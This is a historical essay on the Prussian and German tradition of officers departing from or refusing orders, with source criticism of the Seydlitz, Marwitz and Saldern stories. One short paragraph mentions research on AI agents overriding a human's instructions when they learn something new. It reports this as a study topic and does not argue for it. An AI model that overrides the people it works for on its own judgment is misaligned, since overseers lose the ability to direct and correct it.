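# The Prussian tradition of principled disobedience to orders

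## What the norm says and what would count as evidence for it

Prussian military tradition holds that an officer may, and sometimes must, depart from an order that conflicts with the evident purpose of his mission, and must then answer for what he did. Prussia was the north German kingdom that united Germany under its king in 1871, and its officers carried the norm into the German armies that fought until 1945. The plainest official wording comes late, in the infantry drill regulations of 1906, translated in Sonnenberger's *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (2013). If events have overtaken an order, or the superior could not see enough of the situation when he gave it, the subordinate has a duty "not to obey or to alter the execution of orders received". He must report this, and "the full responsibility for not obeying the order remains with him."

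The regulation is meant for situations like this invented one. A colonel orders a major to hold a bridge until six in the evening so that the regiment's ammunition wagons can cross. The colonel needs the ammunition for a battle the next morning. At noon the wagon master finds the road to the bridge flooded and turns towards a ford four miles upstream. The major learns of this and also sees enemy cavalry riding for the ford. The colonel is two hours away on horseback. If the major stays at the bridge, he obeys the order to the letter, but the regiment probably loses its ammunition. If he marches to the ford, he breaks the order but protects the ammunition the colonel needs.

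The order is the instruction to do a particular thing at a particular place and time, here to hold this bridge until six. The mission (in German, *Auftrag*) is the task defined by its result, here getting the wagons safely over the river. The purpose is the reason the colonel wants that result, which is to have ammunition for tomorrow's battle. German usage often combines mission and purpose, and David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* glosses *Auftrag* as "purpose and objective". But if the army gives up the battle and retreats, wagons that have crossed the river are on the wrong bank, and a major who completes his mission has defeated its purpose.

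Clemens Spohn, an early twentieth-century military writer whose work appears in English in the newsletter Tactical Notebook, constructed a similar problem around a badly drafted order. A battalion is told to occupy a hill and cover the regiment's left flank. Once the regiment moves, the battalion commander must either abandon the hill or leave the flank open. Spohn blamed the superior for naming the hill, and remarked that few older officers had escaped orders of this kind. Some apparent disobedience therefore starts with bad drafting. If the order had only assigned the task of guarding the flank, the commander could have followed the regiment without disobeying.

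That remedy lets the subordinate choose how to carry out his mission, but not change the mission itself. This is the everyday part of *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of commanding by mission. If the colonel says only "get the wagons across", the major may put his guns on either bank without disobeying anyone. The norm begins to matter when the major has to depart from the colonel's order, which even the norm's supporters considered rare. Stahel cites a 1944 German training document that put deviation from the order at 5 percent and adherence at 95.

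### Three different acts

The major departs from the order when he marches to the ford, because the order no longer serves its purpose. Sonnenberger, a German staff officer, tests such a departure by asking whether the commander would have given the same mission if he had known how the situation would develop. In his account of current German doctrine, the subordinate must also need to act fast and be unable to get a decision from above in time. The major meets all of these conditions. He knows about the flood and the cavalry, the colonel does not, and a rider would need four hours to go and return.

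If the colonel instead tells the major to plunder the house of a miller he dislikes, who lives beside the bridge, and the major declines, this is refusal on grounds of honour. It means leaving undone an act one thinks shameful or unlawful, without putting another plan in its place. Sonnenberger's test doesn't help the major, because the colonel knows all about the miller and would give the same order again. The major needs a different argument, about what an officer may decently or lawfully do. That argument justifies refusing to plunder the house, but it wouldn't entitle him to move the battalion on his own initiative. Sonnenberger excludes criminal orders from his study of initiative because German law obliges a soldier to disobey them whatever the tactical situation.

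In another variation of the case, the major comes to believe that his king is fighting on the wrong side and signs a truce with the commander of the enemy cavalry. The colonel could not have authorized a truce, so what the colonel would have wanted is irrelevant. Fröhlich (2014) describes the historical counterpart in *Die Konvention von Tauroggen und die Instrumentalisierung eines Mythos*. When General Yorck took his Prussian corps out of Napoleon's war against Russia in 1812, he assumed the sovereign's right to decide who was friend and who was enemy. Such a decision by a subordinate is an unauthorized political initiative.

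The case for marching to the ford is that the major can see things the colonel cannot. He has no such advantage at the mill, but his objection there does not depend on one. With the truce, the king probably has the advantage, because he knows more about his treaties and allies than a major at a bridge does. A mistake about the truce can also be harder to undo. A colonel who disagrees about the ford can send the battalion back by nightfall, but a king whose officer has signed a truce may find that his ally already treats it as royal policy.

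Writers on the tradition often fail to distinguish these acts. Jörg Muth, a historian of officer education, wrote of a virtue that required an officer to disobey "when justified by honor and circumstances", which combines two different justifications. The passage appears in Feral Jundi's blog post *Leadership* (2015), which also retells Muth's examples. The Prince of Hesse-Homburg, who attacked at Fehrbellin in 1675 before his ruler arrived, and the cavalry general Seydlitz, who held back his charge at Zorndorf in 1758, seem to have departed from an order or a rule. Colonel von der Marwitz refused to loot a castle on grounds of honour. Yorck made a political decision. Ludwig Beck, a former chief of the German General Staff, spoke of a point at which conscience forbids an officer to carry out a command. That describes refusal, but he then joined a plot to kill Hitler, which went much further.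 If the Zorndorf story is true, it supports departing from an order or a rule, but not a political decision like Yorck's.

Researchers now discuss a version of the norm for AI systems that carry out a plan a person has approved, because such a system can learn something partway through that the person did not know. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) examines when an autonomous agent should override a human teammate's instruction, *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models that choice with game theory, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies the military idea of a commander's intent to robots.

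### The officer, his king and the distance between them

A Prussian officer's highest commander was also his sovereign. Frederick II, who reigned from 1740 to 1786, led his army in person, made treaties, and decided whom to promote or punish. He would therefore judge any officer who departed from his orders. Two of the tradition's favourite stories are about Frederick's officers, but in *General Principles of War*, the confidential instructions he issued to his generals in 1753, he praised an army in which no one talks, all act, and "the command of the general is promptly followed".

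Officers swore their oath to the king. An 1889 article in the military weekly *Militär-Wochenblatt* (available in English as *The Ideology of the Officer Corps*, from German History in Documents and Images) concluded from that oath that officers owed the monarch unconditional personal loyalty, defence of his prerogatives, and a loyalty "so much more than mere obedience". An officer could take that last phrase as permission to disobey the king's orders to serve the king's interest, but hardly as permission to make peace on his own, since war and peace were among the prerogatives he had sworn to defend. However, the article is about politics and social standing and does not discuss orders in battle.

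An officer who justified disobedience by appealing to honour was invoking a code that, in Wilhelm I's version, included the duty to obey. *Kaiser Wilhelm I on the Social Ethos of Prussian Officers*, his 1879 decree on the officers' professional tribunals, calls honour the officer's greatest treasure and lists "self-abnegating obedience", along with courage and truthfulness, among the things honour cannot exist without.

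Distance, as much as doctrine, made the question a practical one. Sonnenberger gives the times for the night before the battle of Königgrätz, where Prussia beat Austria in 1866. The commander of the Prussian First Army, who had found the Austrians in front of him, sent a letter to the neighbouring Second Army at 9:30 in the evening and an aide to the king shortly afterwards. The king and his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, agreed on a new plan, and their rider reached the Second Army's headquarters with it at 4:00 in the morning. On the way he had left word with General von Bonin that his corps could advance at once, but Bonin preferred to wait for orders from his direct superior. Those orders came between 7:15 and 7:45, and his leading troops set off at 9:30.

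Political answers could take even longer. According to History of War's *Convention of Tauroggen, 30 December 1812*, the king ordered Yorck's arrest on 6 January 1813, a week after Yorck signed the convention. Radio later removed much of this delay, and Stahel reports that between the world wars some German officers asked whether the problem that independence was meant to solve was still as great.

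### From 1675 to 1945

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 | The Prince of Hesse-Homburg attacks the Swedes at Fehrbellin without waiting for the Elector of Brandenburg | Feral Jundi |
| 1758 | Seydlitz, as the story goes, refuses to charge at Zorndorf when the king tells him to | Feral Jundi |
| About 1761 | Marwitz refuses to plunder Hubertusburg, a hunting lodge of the Elector of Saxony | Feral Jundi |
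| 1806 | Napoleon crushes Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt, and reformers begin to rebuild the army | Sonnenberger |
| 1812 | Yorck signs the Convention of Tauroggen with a Russian general | Fröhlich |
| 1858 | The Prince Regent, later Wilhelm I, warns superiors against premature interference with their subordinates | Stahel |
| 1866–71 | Prussia defeats Austria and then, with its German allies, France | Sonnenberger |
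| 1888 | New drill regulations make independent action a general rule | Sonnenberger |
| 1906 | The infantry regulations state a duty to depart from an order that events have overtaken | Sonnenberger |
| 1914 | General von Kluck turns the German First Army in a new direction on his own decision, shortly before the Marne | Sonnenberger |
| 1919 | General von Below offers to play "Yorck" if the government signs the peace treaty, and loses his post | Fröhlich |
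| 1944–45 | Beck takes part in the plot against Hitler, and Germany's defeat follows within a year | Feral Jundi |

Historians disagree about whether these dates belong to one continuous tradition. Muth, in *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* (2016), an article for the website The Strategy Bridge, puts the origin of *Auftragstaktik* in the seventeenth century. Stahel, who follows the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider, starts with the order of 1858 and finds the word itself only in the 1890s, when officers were quarrelling bitterly over whether the practice was wise. Stahel's account is better supported, because he can point to the order and the quarrel, while Muth's article offers no source for the earlier date. But the dispute is about a system of command, and individual acts of disobedience may be older than the system. The more likely problem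 is that nineteenth-century officers looked for precedents for a new practice and embellished the stories they found.

### What the evidence is like

One of the best-known statements of the norm, and one of the worst attested, comes from Prince Friedrich Karl of Prussia, who commanded an army corps. In an essay on the spirit of Prussian officers, written after the 1858 reforms, he told of a staff officer who calmly carried out an order and was rebuked by a general, who said the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. Friedrich Karl did not name either man or say what the order was. The story is very weak evidence that the exchange took place, but quite good evidence that a royal prince in high command liked it and expected his readers to see the point.

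At the other end are papers that the people involved wrote or signed at the time. The Convention of Tauroggen has numbered articles, and Yorck exchanged letters with the Russian governor of Riga for weeks beforehand. Eckardt published documents on the affair in *Yorck und Paulucci* (1865). A treaty article can establish what Yorck promised, though, and still leave his reasons open. A tombstone, memoirs, a play, drill regulations and the findings of courts fall between the anecdote and the treaty. The 1906 regulations are strong evidence of what the high command wanted, but they don't reliably show what captains did.

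The record also favours disobedience that succeeded. Sonnenberger observes that, in the historical examples, people seem able to judge a departure from orders only afterwards, by whether it worked. A major who reaches the ford in time to save the wagons is remembered in an anecdote, while one who arrives too late is court-martialled or forgotten. The stories also change as they are retold. Muth says that officers repeated them countless times "in an abundance of variations", and the blog post that quotes him introduces further errors. It places Fehrbellin in the Thirty Years War, which had ended in 1648, moves Jena from 1806 to 1812, and has Yorck sign his treaty with France.

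Three questions help with material of this kind: what the superior ordered, what the officer did, and how we know. The first answer should include the order's wording and time, if they survive. There may have been no order. Fröhlich finds that Yorck's king told him neither to stay with the French nor to go over to the Russians. The second answer should say whether the officer departed from the order, refused it or made policy, and whether he reported the act. The third depends on the sources. Suppose the major's grandson publishes the story of the ford fifty years later, including a memorable remark to the colonel's messenger. The colonel's written order, with a time on it, and the major's report from that evening would be enough to establish the departure, but the grandson would still be the only source for the remark.

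## A battlefield anecdote: Seydlitz at Zorndorf in 1758

Friedrich Wilhelm von Seydlitz commanded the cavalry on the Prussian left when Frederick II fought the Russians at Zorndorf on 25 August 1758. According to the story, the king repeatedly ordered him to attack, and Seydlitz refused. He replied that the king could have his head after the battle, but that he hoped to be allowed to use it in the king's service until then. He then charged at a moment of his own choosing and rescued the army. The charge certainly happened, but the refusal and the reply are much harder to verify.

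### The battle up to the charge

Prussia was then two years into the Seven Years War, fighting Austria, Russia, France and Sweden. A Russian army under General Fermor had occupied East Prussia in January, and in mid-August it began to shell Küstrin, a fortress on the river Oder within reach of Berlin. Frederick marched north from Silesia and crossed the river on 23 August, hoping to destroy the Russians before the Austrians could join them. *Eine unbekannte Quelle zur Schlacht bei Zorndorf*, Hartmann's edition of a report by someone who was with the Russian army, cites estimates of 36,000 Prussians and 42,590 Russians. The Prussians had more cavalry, about 10,500 against 8,300, and the Russians had more infantry.

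Frederick marched round the Russians and came at them from the south, which left them with a small river, the Mietzel, and its marshes at their backs. Three boggy ravines ran across the battlefield towards the river. The westernmost, the Zabern ground, was 15 to 20 feet deep and steep in places, and the Russian right wing rested on it. Seydlitz stood on its western side. To attack, he would have to take his horses down into the ravine, through the bog and up again within reach of the enemy. Low hills and a small wood north of Zorndorf village blocked the king's view across the middle of the field, and by late morning there was thick dust and gun smoke as well.

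Frederick meant to crush the Russian right with infantry attacking in depth while he held back his own right wing. According to Niderost's modern popular account of the battle, General Manteuffel was to lead with eight battalions, General Kanitz to follow close behind with fifteen, and General Dohna to keep another eleven out of the fight. The guns opened fire at about nine and stopped just before eleven. Manteuffel then advanced until he met the Russian infantry at 40 paces.

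Kanitz had seen Dohna's wing drawing away to the east, feared for his own right flank, and slanted his battalions across to close the gap, so he was not behind Manteuffel. Frederick had planned a deep attack, but it landed as a thin line about two kilometres long. The Russians counter-attacked with the bayonet, and their cavalry rode into a gap that had opened between Manteuffel's left and the ravine. Manteuffel's men ran, and then Kanitz's did too. The king dismounted, took a regiment's colour and tried to lead them back, but hardly anyone noticed him in the dust and noise.

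Prince Moritz of Anhalt-Dessau was the first to help. He galloped to the reserve cavalry near the village and brought its dragoons against the pursuing Russians. Then Seydlitz came over the Zabern ground with about 5,000 horsemen, by Thomas Carlyle's count in *History Of Friedrich II of Prussia*. His men had already found the places where horses could cross. The regiments went over in three groups, re-formed on the far side and struck the flank of Russians who had lost their order in the chase.

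By early afternoon the Russian right was no longer an effective fighting force. But the remaining Russians formed a new front, and the armies fought until evening without a clear result. Hartmann quotes the German General Staff's count of nearly 12,800 Prussian losses, about a third of the Prussians engaged, and about 20,700 Russian losses.

### Looking for a source

In Niderost's full version of the anecdote, the king sends "message after message", and Seydlitz tells the messengers that "after the battle my head is at his disposal". Niderost gives no source for the words.

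Carlyle, who wrote about a century after the battle, tells it differently. In his account, the king sees the Russians pour into the gap and gives a single order, "Seidlitz, now!", which Seydlitz promptly obeys. Carlyle drew on the older German histories and on Tielcke, a Saxon artillery captain who was at the battle, and he loved picturesque stories. If he knew this one, he probably didn't believe it. But he may not have come across it, so his omission is only a mild reason for doubt.

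Niderost's own timings are a stronger reason to doubt the story. He has the infantry advance just before eleven and the fighting die down at about noon. The advance, several volleys at close range, a Russian bayonet charge, the flight of two bodies of infantry, Seydlitz's charge and a long spell of sabring all have to fit into that hour. He puts the king's messages after the infantry had broken, which leaves very little time for one rider to reach Seydlitz and return with a refusal, and even less for several. Nobody timed these events precisely, and Carlyle has the massacre on the Russian right continue until about one o'clock, so the timings don't rule the story out. The messages could also have started earlier, while Manteuffel was still advancing, but then the king would have been asking for support for an attack still under way, not for rescue from a rout as in the usual telling.

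The eyewitness report that Hartmann published does not name Seydlitz, but this omission is not evidence for or against the anecdote. Hartmann thinks the eyewitness belonged to the suite of Prince Carl of Saxony, an observer with the Russian army who had to flee the field. A member of that suite could not have known what passed between Seydlitz and the king.

Andrew Mitchell, the British envoy, was far better placed, because he was with Frederick at the battle. Carlyle describes a scene from that evening in which Mitchell congratulates the king, who looks at Seydlitz and says that without him things would be in a bad way. Seydlitz blushes, stammers that the cavalry did its duty, and recommends his second-in-command for promotion. Carlyle took the scene from the historian Preuss, and adds in a note that Mitchell mentions the interview but "nothing of Seidlitz". This is the only famous Zorndorf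 remark that a reader can check against the record of someone who was present, and that record omits it. Mitchell may have had other things to report, but the omission is a warning that a good line could easily be added to the story of a real event. The blushing, stammering Seydlitz of this scene is also hard to reconcile with the man who supposedly sent the king an epigram under fire.

The king is a poor witness to anything that embarrassed him. His official account of the battle put Prussian losses at 1,645, roughly an eighth of the General Staff's figure, and Hartmann considers the number propaganda. He also wrote to a relative that the Russians had been 70,000 strong. Since he gave figures like these, he had little reason to publicize that one of his generals had refused him several times. His silence would therefore hardly count against the refusal, though a mention of it would be excellent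 evidence.

The likeliest places for the story to have first appeared in print are the early biographies of Seydlitz by Blankenburg and Karl August Varnhagen von Ense. Varnhagen's *Leben des Generals Freiherrn von Seydlitz* came out in 1834, 76 years after the battle, so he had to depend on papers or second-hand stories. None of these accounts cites a contemporary source for the reply, and its first printing remains untraced. A letter or diary from 1758 may yet settle the matter. Until then, it is sensible to accept that Seydlitz timed his attack well but to treat the words as unproven.

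### Was it disobedience?

Even if the story is true, whether Seydlitz disobeyed depends on the wording of the order, which no version preserves. If the king's aide said "attack the Russian right", Seydlitz could choose when to attack without disobeying, just as the major in the bridge example could put his guns on either bank. Choosing when to cross a bog was part of a cavalry general's job. Later Prussian manuals distinguished this kind of latitude in method from departure from an order. If the aide said "attack at once", the time was part of the order, and Seydlitz departed from it.

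The anecdote is a story of disobedience only if the king really did repeat his order to attack, and the repeated messages are among its least certain details. When the first message arrives, Seydlitz can reasonably suppose that the king does not know how things look from the ravine. He holds back, and his refusal goes to the king. The king then sends the second message knowing that his cavalry general objects. By the third, it is difficult to maintain that "attack" leaves the timing open.

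The best argument for Seydlitz is that he was better placed than Frederick to judge when to charge. He knew where horses could cross and how badly the crossing would disorder them, and he could see whether the Russians were still in their ranks, which mattered most. Frederick, on the other side of the dust, could see that his infantry was in trouble and perhaps not much else. A mass of cavalry can deliver one heavy charge before the horses are exhausted, so charging too early would have used up the king's last large reserve on the left.

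The afternoon's fighting gives this argument some support. Seydlitz charged again when part of the Prussian line gave way. Hartmann writes that he noticed the flight and intervened, while Carlyle admits he doesn't know whether the king ordered the charge. This time the cavalry met Russian infantry standing in close order, and according to Hartmann the attack lost its force against them. The horses were tired by then and the ground was different, but the result suggests what might have happened in the morning if the squadrons had scrambled out of the Zabern ground and faced unbroken battalions.

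The anecdote leaves out the harm done by waiting. While the cavalry stood still, Manteuffel's battalions were being shot to pieces. The regiments that broke in the morning were of little use for the rest of the day. In the afternoon, Hartmann writes, they mistook their own dragoons for Russian cavalry and ran again, and a last Prussian attack that evening failed because these same troops gave way. An earlier, weaker charge might have kept some of them in the fight. The ravine separated Seydlitz from them, and perhaps he could not have reached them in time. If he could have, the king might well have preferred to save his infantry, even if the charge was less spectacular.

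Seydlitz changed the time of the attack, but whether he kept its purpose depends on what that purpose was. It could have been to destroy the Russian right or to relieve the Prussian left. Waiting until the Russians fell into disorder made sense if the aim was to destroy their right, but relieving the Prussian left was urgent. Seydlitz may have judged that one well-timed charge would do both, and if so he was largely right. He was still making a judgement about what the king wanted most, which he could not determine just by seeing the battlefield clearly.

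Sonnenberger's conditions for departing from an order, described earlier, only partly fit this case. If the Russians were still in good order, the king would probably not have given the same command had he known what Seydlitz knew, and there was certainly a need to act fast. But Seydlitz could still communicate with his superior. In the story, the messengers reach him repeatedly and ride back with his answer. He could have sent a reason with them, such as that the Russian line was still closed up and he would cross as soon as it broke. This would have taken no longer to say than the remark about his head, and it would have given Frederick the one fact he lacked. The king could then have withdrawn the order or insisted on it knowing the situation.

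In the reply as it stands, Seydlitz offers to take the consequences but gives the king no information. Under the 1906 regulations, he would still have owed the king a report.

In making the offer, Seydlitz conceded that the king had the right to judge him, which he would not have done by simply ignoring the messengers. The offer also gave him a reason to be careful, since he would be punished if he was wrong. But he was risking somewhat less than his words suggest. The short biography *Friedrich Wilhelm von Seydlitz* records that Frederick had promoted him to lieutenant-general and given him the Order of the Black Eagle the year before, both on the night of a victory. As a favourite, he could expect some indulgence. And if the charge had come too late, the king would have lost a battle close to his capital, and punishing Seydlitz would not have undone the loss.

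### Other generals on the same morning

Zorndorf is a better test of local knowledge than the anecdote alone suggests, because other Prussian generals faced much the same choice as Seydlitz, within a few hours and a mile or two of each other.

Kanitz is an awkward case for admirers of Seydlitz, because he too acted on his own responsibility and on sound local information. He saw a gap, which the king could not see, opening on his right as Dohna drew away. His worry was reasonable, since the Russian centre might have come round his flank. But to close the gap he gave up the depth of the attack, which left Manteuffel without the support that Frederick's plan depended on. Seydlitz, if the story is true, changed the timing of his part in the plan but still struck where the king needed him.

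The departure from orders may not have been entirely Kanitz's decision. Niderost writes that he extended his line "against orders", but Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, whom Hartmann quotes, thought the drift almost inevitable. Prussian infantry were trained to keep their alignment towards the right. When the left wing advanced and the right wing stood still, battalions that kept closing to the right would slide sideways as they went forward. If Clausewitz was right, the troops' training made the king's order very hard to carry out, and what looks like disobedience by Kanitz was partly his troops' habit.

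Dohna seems to have made the opposite mistake. Before the battle, Frederick had ordered one wing to attack and the other to stay out of it entirely. Dohna stayed out of it, and apparently also lost touch with Kanitz, while the attack on the left collapsed. But Frederick had been trying since his defeat at Kolin in 1757 to stop his wings from advancing on their own at the wrong moment, and Dohna would have had no cover in front of him if he had advanced. He may have taken the king too literally, but he had good reason to think the king wanted literal obedience.

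General Marschall von Bieberstein commanded the reserve cavalry at the western end of Zorndorf, well placed to hit the Russians as they chased the beaten infantry, but he waited for orders. Prince Moritz arrived and led the dragoons forward shortly before the king's own order to attack came. Platen reported that Frederick gave Marschall a "mauvais compliment" (an ugly sort of compliment) after the battle. The king blamed him for failing to act before the order came, though he had disobeyed nobody. Marschall asked to retire and left the army that same year. This is better evidence of what Frederick expected from his cavalry generals than the remark about Seydlitz's head, because a resignation is easier to check than a conversation.

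These cases do not show that Frederick would have tolerated a refusal. Prince Moritz did without orders what the king was about to order anyway, and Marschall had no instruction to stand still. Neither had to set his own judgement against a command he had received, whereas Seydlitz does, though only in the anecdote.

### What later officers liked about it

Soldiers kept reading about Seydlitz long after anyone could have checked the story. In 1869 a serving French officer, Savin de Larclause of the 3rd Hussars, published a translation of Varnhagen's biography as *Vie de Seydlitz*. As a cavalryman, he probably had more than an antiquarian interest in a foreign general from the previous century.

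German officers had clear reasons to keep retelling the story. Seydlitz is braver than a man who merely obeys, because he accepts danger from his own side as well as from the enemy. He stays loyal throughout and turns out to be right, and his disobedience wins the king the battle. An officer could tell the story at table without seeming to recommend mutiny, since Seydlitz never disputes the king's right to take his head. The story's popularity suggests that many officers wanted to think of obedience in this way, but it is no evidence for what Seydlitz told a messenger at the edge of the Zabern ground. The battle also offered a less flattering example. Kanitz had departed from his orders that same morning, for reasons he could have defended, but officers did not care to retell his story.

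## Inscriptions, memoirs and an archive: the refusal to plunder Hubertusburg

Nobody has found a document that supports the Seydlitz story. The tradition's other favourite story from Frederick's reign at least has an inscription, on a gravestone in the village church at Friedersdorf, east of Berlin. The stone commemorates Johann Friedrich Adolf von der Marwitz, one of Frederick's generals, with the line "Wählte Ungnade, wo Gehorsam nicht Ehre brachte" ("Chose disgrace where obedience did not bring honour"). *Ungnade* means only the loss of a ruler's favour, which could happen to an officer who had done nothing shameful.

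According to the story, Frederick ordered Marwitz during the Seven Years War to plunder Hubertusburg, a hunting palace of the Elector of Saxony, in revenge for the looting of his own palace at Charlottenburg. Marwitz, a colonel in the Gensdarmes, an elite cavalry regiment, refused. Brandenburg Tourism's visitor page, *Friedersdorf*, still presents this as fact. Its English version of his reply is garbled, but seems to mean that such work might suit an officer of some light regiment, but not a commander of His Majesty's Gensdarmes. He lost the king's favour and served again only in the War of the Bavarian Succession in 1778. The page also translates the epitaph as "chose disgrace where grace did not bring glory", which omits the word "obedience" and so loses the epitaph's point.

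The inscription mentions no palace, date or royal command, so it does not identify the order Marwitz disobeyed. The explanation comes from a memoir by his nephew, Friedrich August Ludwig von der Marwitz, who also put up the stone. The stone and the memoir therefore count as one source, and he wrote about 70 years after the supposed event.

In *Befehl verweigert und Ungnade erlitten?*, Werner Meyer tests the nephew's account against the historical literature. He asks whether the refusal was probable, whether it cost Marwitz the king's favour, whether the king unfairly passed him over when appointing regimental chiefs, and whether Marwitz left the army because of injured honour. Meyer concludes that both the refusal and the disgrace are open to grave doubt, and are more legend than established fact.

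The dates alone are reason to doubt the story. The nephew was born in 1777, sixteen years after the plundering, and was four when his uncle died in December 1781. Brandenburg Tourism gives the year of death as 1791. If that were right, the story would be much stronger, because by then the nephew was serving in his uncle's old regiment and could have asked him about it. He must instead have got it from relatives, older officers or family papers, and he did not begin his autobiography until 1832.

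The younger Marwitz also had reasons to like the story. In *Die Kindheit und Jugend eines preußischen Adligen im späten 18. Jahrhundert*, a selection from his autobiography and testament, he tells his children that their family has never striven for earthly goods, only for honour and for what is true and right. He adds that there have been several brilliant examples of this, and calls money an idol that devours everyone who sacrifices to it. His uncle, who turned down a palace full of furniture, was an excellent example. The nephew had also led the landed nobility's opposition to the reforms of Stein and Hardenberg, two of the king's ministers, so a forebear who had honourably defied the crown was useful to him politically. These motives do not show that he invented the story.

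In *Das Oderland* (1863), the novelist Theodor Fontane described the church at Friedersdorf, with its busts, portraits and marble tombs, as something like a cheerful museum. He probably took his account of the family's past from the memoirs, so he is unlikely to be an independent witness to it. The nephew had written that the family gave the country several hundred officers and seven generals in about 140 years, and that fate had chosen him to be the eighth. Fontane gives several hundred officers and eight generals in 150 years, and like the nephew he adds that few families have done better.

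The reply about the light regiment is also suspicious, because a light unit did get the job, and someone who knew this might have made up the remark later to fit. But cavalry officers often looked down on light troops, and a colonel of the Gensdarmes could have said it without knowing who would get the job. A more serious problem for the Marwitz story is that another officer refused the same order that winter, and the evidence for his refusal is much better.

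### Saldern's audience with the king

Frederick spent the winter of 1760–61 in the Apel house, a large town house in Leipzig. On 21 January he sent for Major-General Friedrich Christoph von Saldern. The army chaplain Küster published an account of their conversation in 1793, and Carlyle retells it in *History of Friedrich II. of Prussia, Vol. XX. (of XXI.)* (2008 edition).

In October, during a short enemy occupation of Berlin, Saxon troops had wrecked Charlottenburg and plundered two other royal residences. Frederick protested for three months, through his envoy at the Imperial Diet and through the English resident in Warsaw, where the Elector of Saxony also reigned as king of Poland, but got no reply. Frederick knew how much the elector loved hunting and decided to do to Hubertusburg, the elector's hunting lodge, what the Saxons had done to Charlottenburg.

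Saldern was an obvious choice for the work. After the battle of Liegnitz the previous August, he had collected and sent off 6,000 prisoners, 82 guns and 5,000 muskets in four hours. The king told him to leave quietly the next morning with infantry and cavalry, surround the palace, and have the furnishings carefully packed and listed. Frederick said he wanted nothing for himself. The money would go to the field hospitals, and he would not forget Saldern when he distributed it.

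Saldern usually said yes at once, but this time he stood silent for a moment, then said the order was against his honour and his oath. Frederick answered calmly that Saldern would be right if the method did not serve a good purpose. He explained that great lords feel nothing when someone tears their subjects' hair, so one has to take hold of their own. He gave the order again. Saldern said he would immediately attack the enemy and his batteries, but could not do this. When Frederick went through his reasons once more, Saldern said the king would "easily find another person in my stead". Frederick turned away angrily, remarked that Saldern did not want to become rich, and walked out.

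Saldern reported sick and left the service. After the peace the king called him back, made him inspector of the troops at Magdeburg, and in 1766 promoted him to lieutenant-general.

Küster's account is far better evidence than the stone at Friedersdorf, though it has weaknesses. He published it 32 years after the event, when both Saldern and the king were dead. No third person appears in the scene, so the wording presumably goes back to Saldern, and Küster was writing an admiring portrait of him. The king's parting line is so neat that it may have been polished in retelling. Carlyle also adds details of his own, such as the king's voice rising, which he qualifies with "I suppose".

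But Küster himself also remembered officers and common soldiers discussing the case in every tent, and chaplains arguing about what they should preach to a man whose king's orders went against his conscience. It would be hard to invent a refusal that the whole army had talked about. Saldern's departure and recall also left traces that historians can check, much as Marschall's resignation did after Zorndorf. It is reasonable to accept that Saldern refused and to treat the dialogue as approximate.

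Carlyle calls this the only flat refusal Frederick ever received, "so far as I know". His claim is incompatible with a refusal by Marwitz and with the one by Seydlitz.

Frederick could have given the order to both Saldern and Marwitz. But if Marwitz refused first, it is odd that the king was so surprised when Saldern objected. If Saldern refused first, Marwitz had only one night to refuse as well, because by Küster's timetable another officer set out the next day. The simpler explanation is that at some point in 70 years the Marwitz family, perhaps innocently, attributed Saldern's refusal to their own general.

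### The steward's report

The Saxon steward George Samuel Götze was in charge of Hubertusburg when the Prussians came. In 1761 he wrote a 38-page "most humbly obedient report" on sixteen weeks of plundering, which is now in the state archive in Dresden. It was not published until 2010. Claus Legal, a retired television editor, and Gert Legal, a retired doctor, have written several books centred on it. *Friedrich II. Im Schatten des Preußenkönigs* (Legal and Legal, 2022) quotes a typical older account for contrast. In that account, the plundering took place in 1760, the officer Quintus Icilius stripped the palace from cellar to roof, and a Jesuit priest saved the chapel by pleading with the king. The Legals find such accounts wholly at odds with Götze's report.

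Quintus Icilius's real name was Carl Gottlieb Guischardt. He enrolled at Halle at fifteen to study theology, became an authority on ancient warfare, and rose to command a free battalion, a unit of light infantry raised for the war. He was one of Frederick's favourite companions. In Küster's account he takes Saldern's place, and Carlyle describes him setting off "cheerfully".

Götze, however, reported that before any order to plunder the palace arrived, he told Quintus he was afraid for it. According to the passage printed in Legal and Legal's *Friedrich II. von Preußen und Quintus Icilius* (2020), Quintus assured him that he could not possibly agree to such a commission. The king then ordered the Second Quintus Free Battalion, quartered nearby at Oschatz, to plunder Hubertusburg, and it did.

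Götze had an interest in recording this assurance, because he had to explain to his employer how the palace in his care had lost its contents. It helped him to show that he had seen the danger and that an officer had reassured him. But a Saxon who had just spent sixteen weeks watching Prussians carry off the furniture had little reason to make their commander look more scrupulous than he was. Quintus probably did say something like it. He may have meant it, or he may only have wanted to calm an anxious old man.

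In either case Quintus had not refused anything. He risked nothing by telling a Saxon steward that he would never accept such an order, whereas Saldern had to say so to the king. Quintus also had more to lose than Saldern, who came from an old noble family. Quintus was a commoner whom Frederick had ennobled in 1759, and his position depended on the king's liking for him. *Friedrich II. Des Preußenkönigs untertäniger Diener Quintus Icilius* (Legal and Legal, 2024) quotes the historian Jürgen Luh's view that Frederick and Quintus could only ever be master and servant. That makes Quintus's obedience easier to understand but hardly excuses it.

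The plundering took much longer than "next day" suggests. Götze dates its start to Sunday 18 January 1761. A Lieutenant Thiele commanded the detachment in the palace from 30 January and stayed until about four o'clock on 7 May, when he left in a hurry with his last eleven men. Three of them deserted into the forest, where gamekeepers and poachers caught them. For most of the plundering, therefore, a lieutenant was carrying out an order that a major-general had refused and a favourite of the king had said he could never accept.

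What happened to the proceeds is less certain. Carlyle says that the hospitals were to have 100,000 thalers and Quintus the rest, and that people thought he did very well out of it. Küster mentions scandals, especially over the sale of the furniture, which went against the king's intentions. Frederick teased Quintus about the affair for the rest of his life. Frederick had told Saldern that he wanted none of the furnishings, but Legal and Legal report that mirrors, candelabra and Meissen porcelain from Hubertusburg later decorated the New Palace he built at Potsdam. He may have changed his mind, or the hospitals may always have been partly an excuse.

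Küster and Götze give conflicting dates. In Küster's account, the king orders Saldern on 21 January to go to the palace "to-morrow morning", and Quintus leaves on the 22nd. According to Götze, the plundering had by then been going on for four days. Different calendars do not explain the discrepancy, because Prussia and Saxony used the same one.

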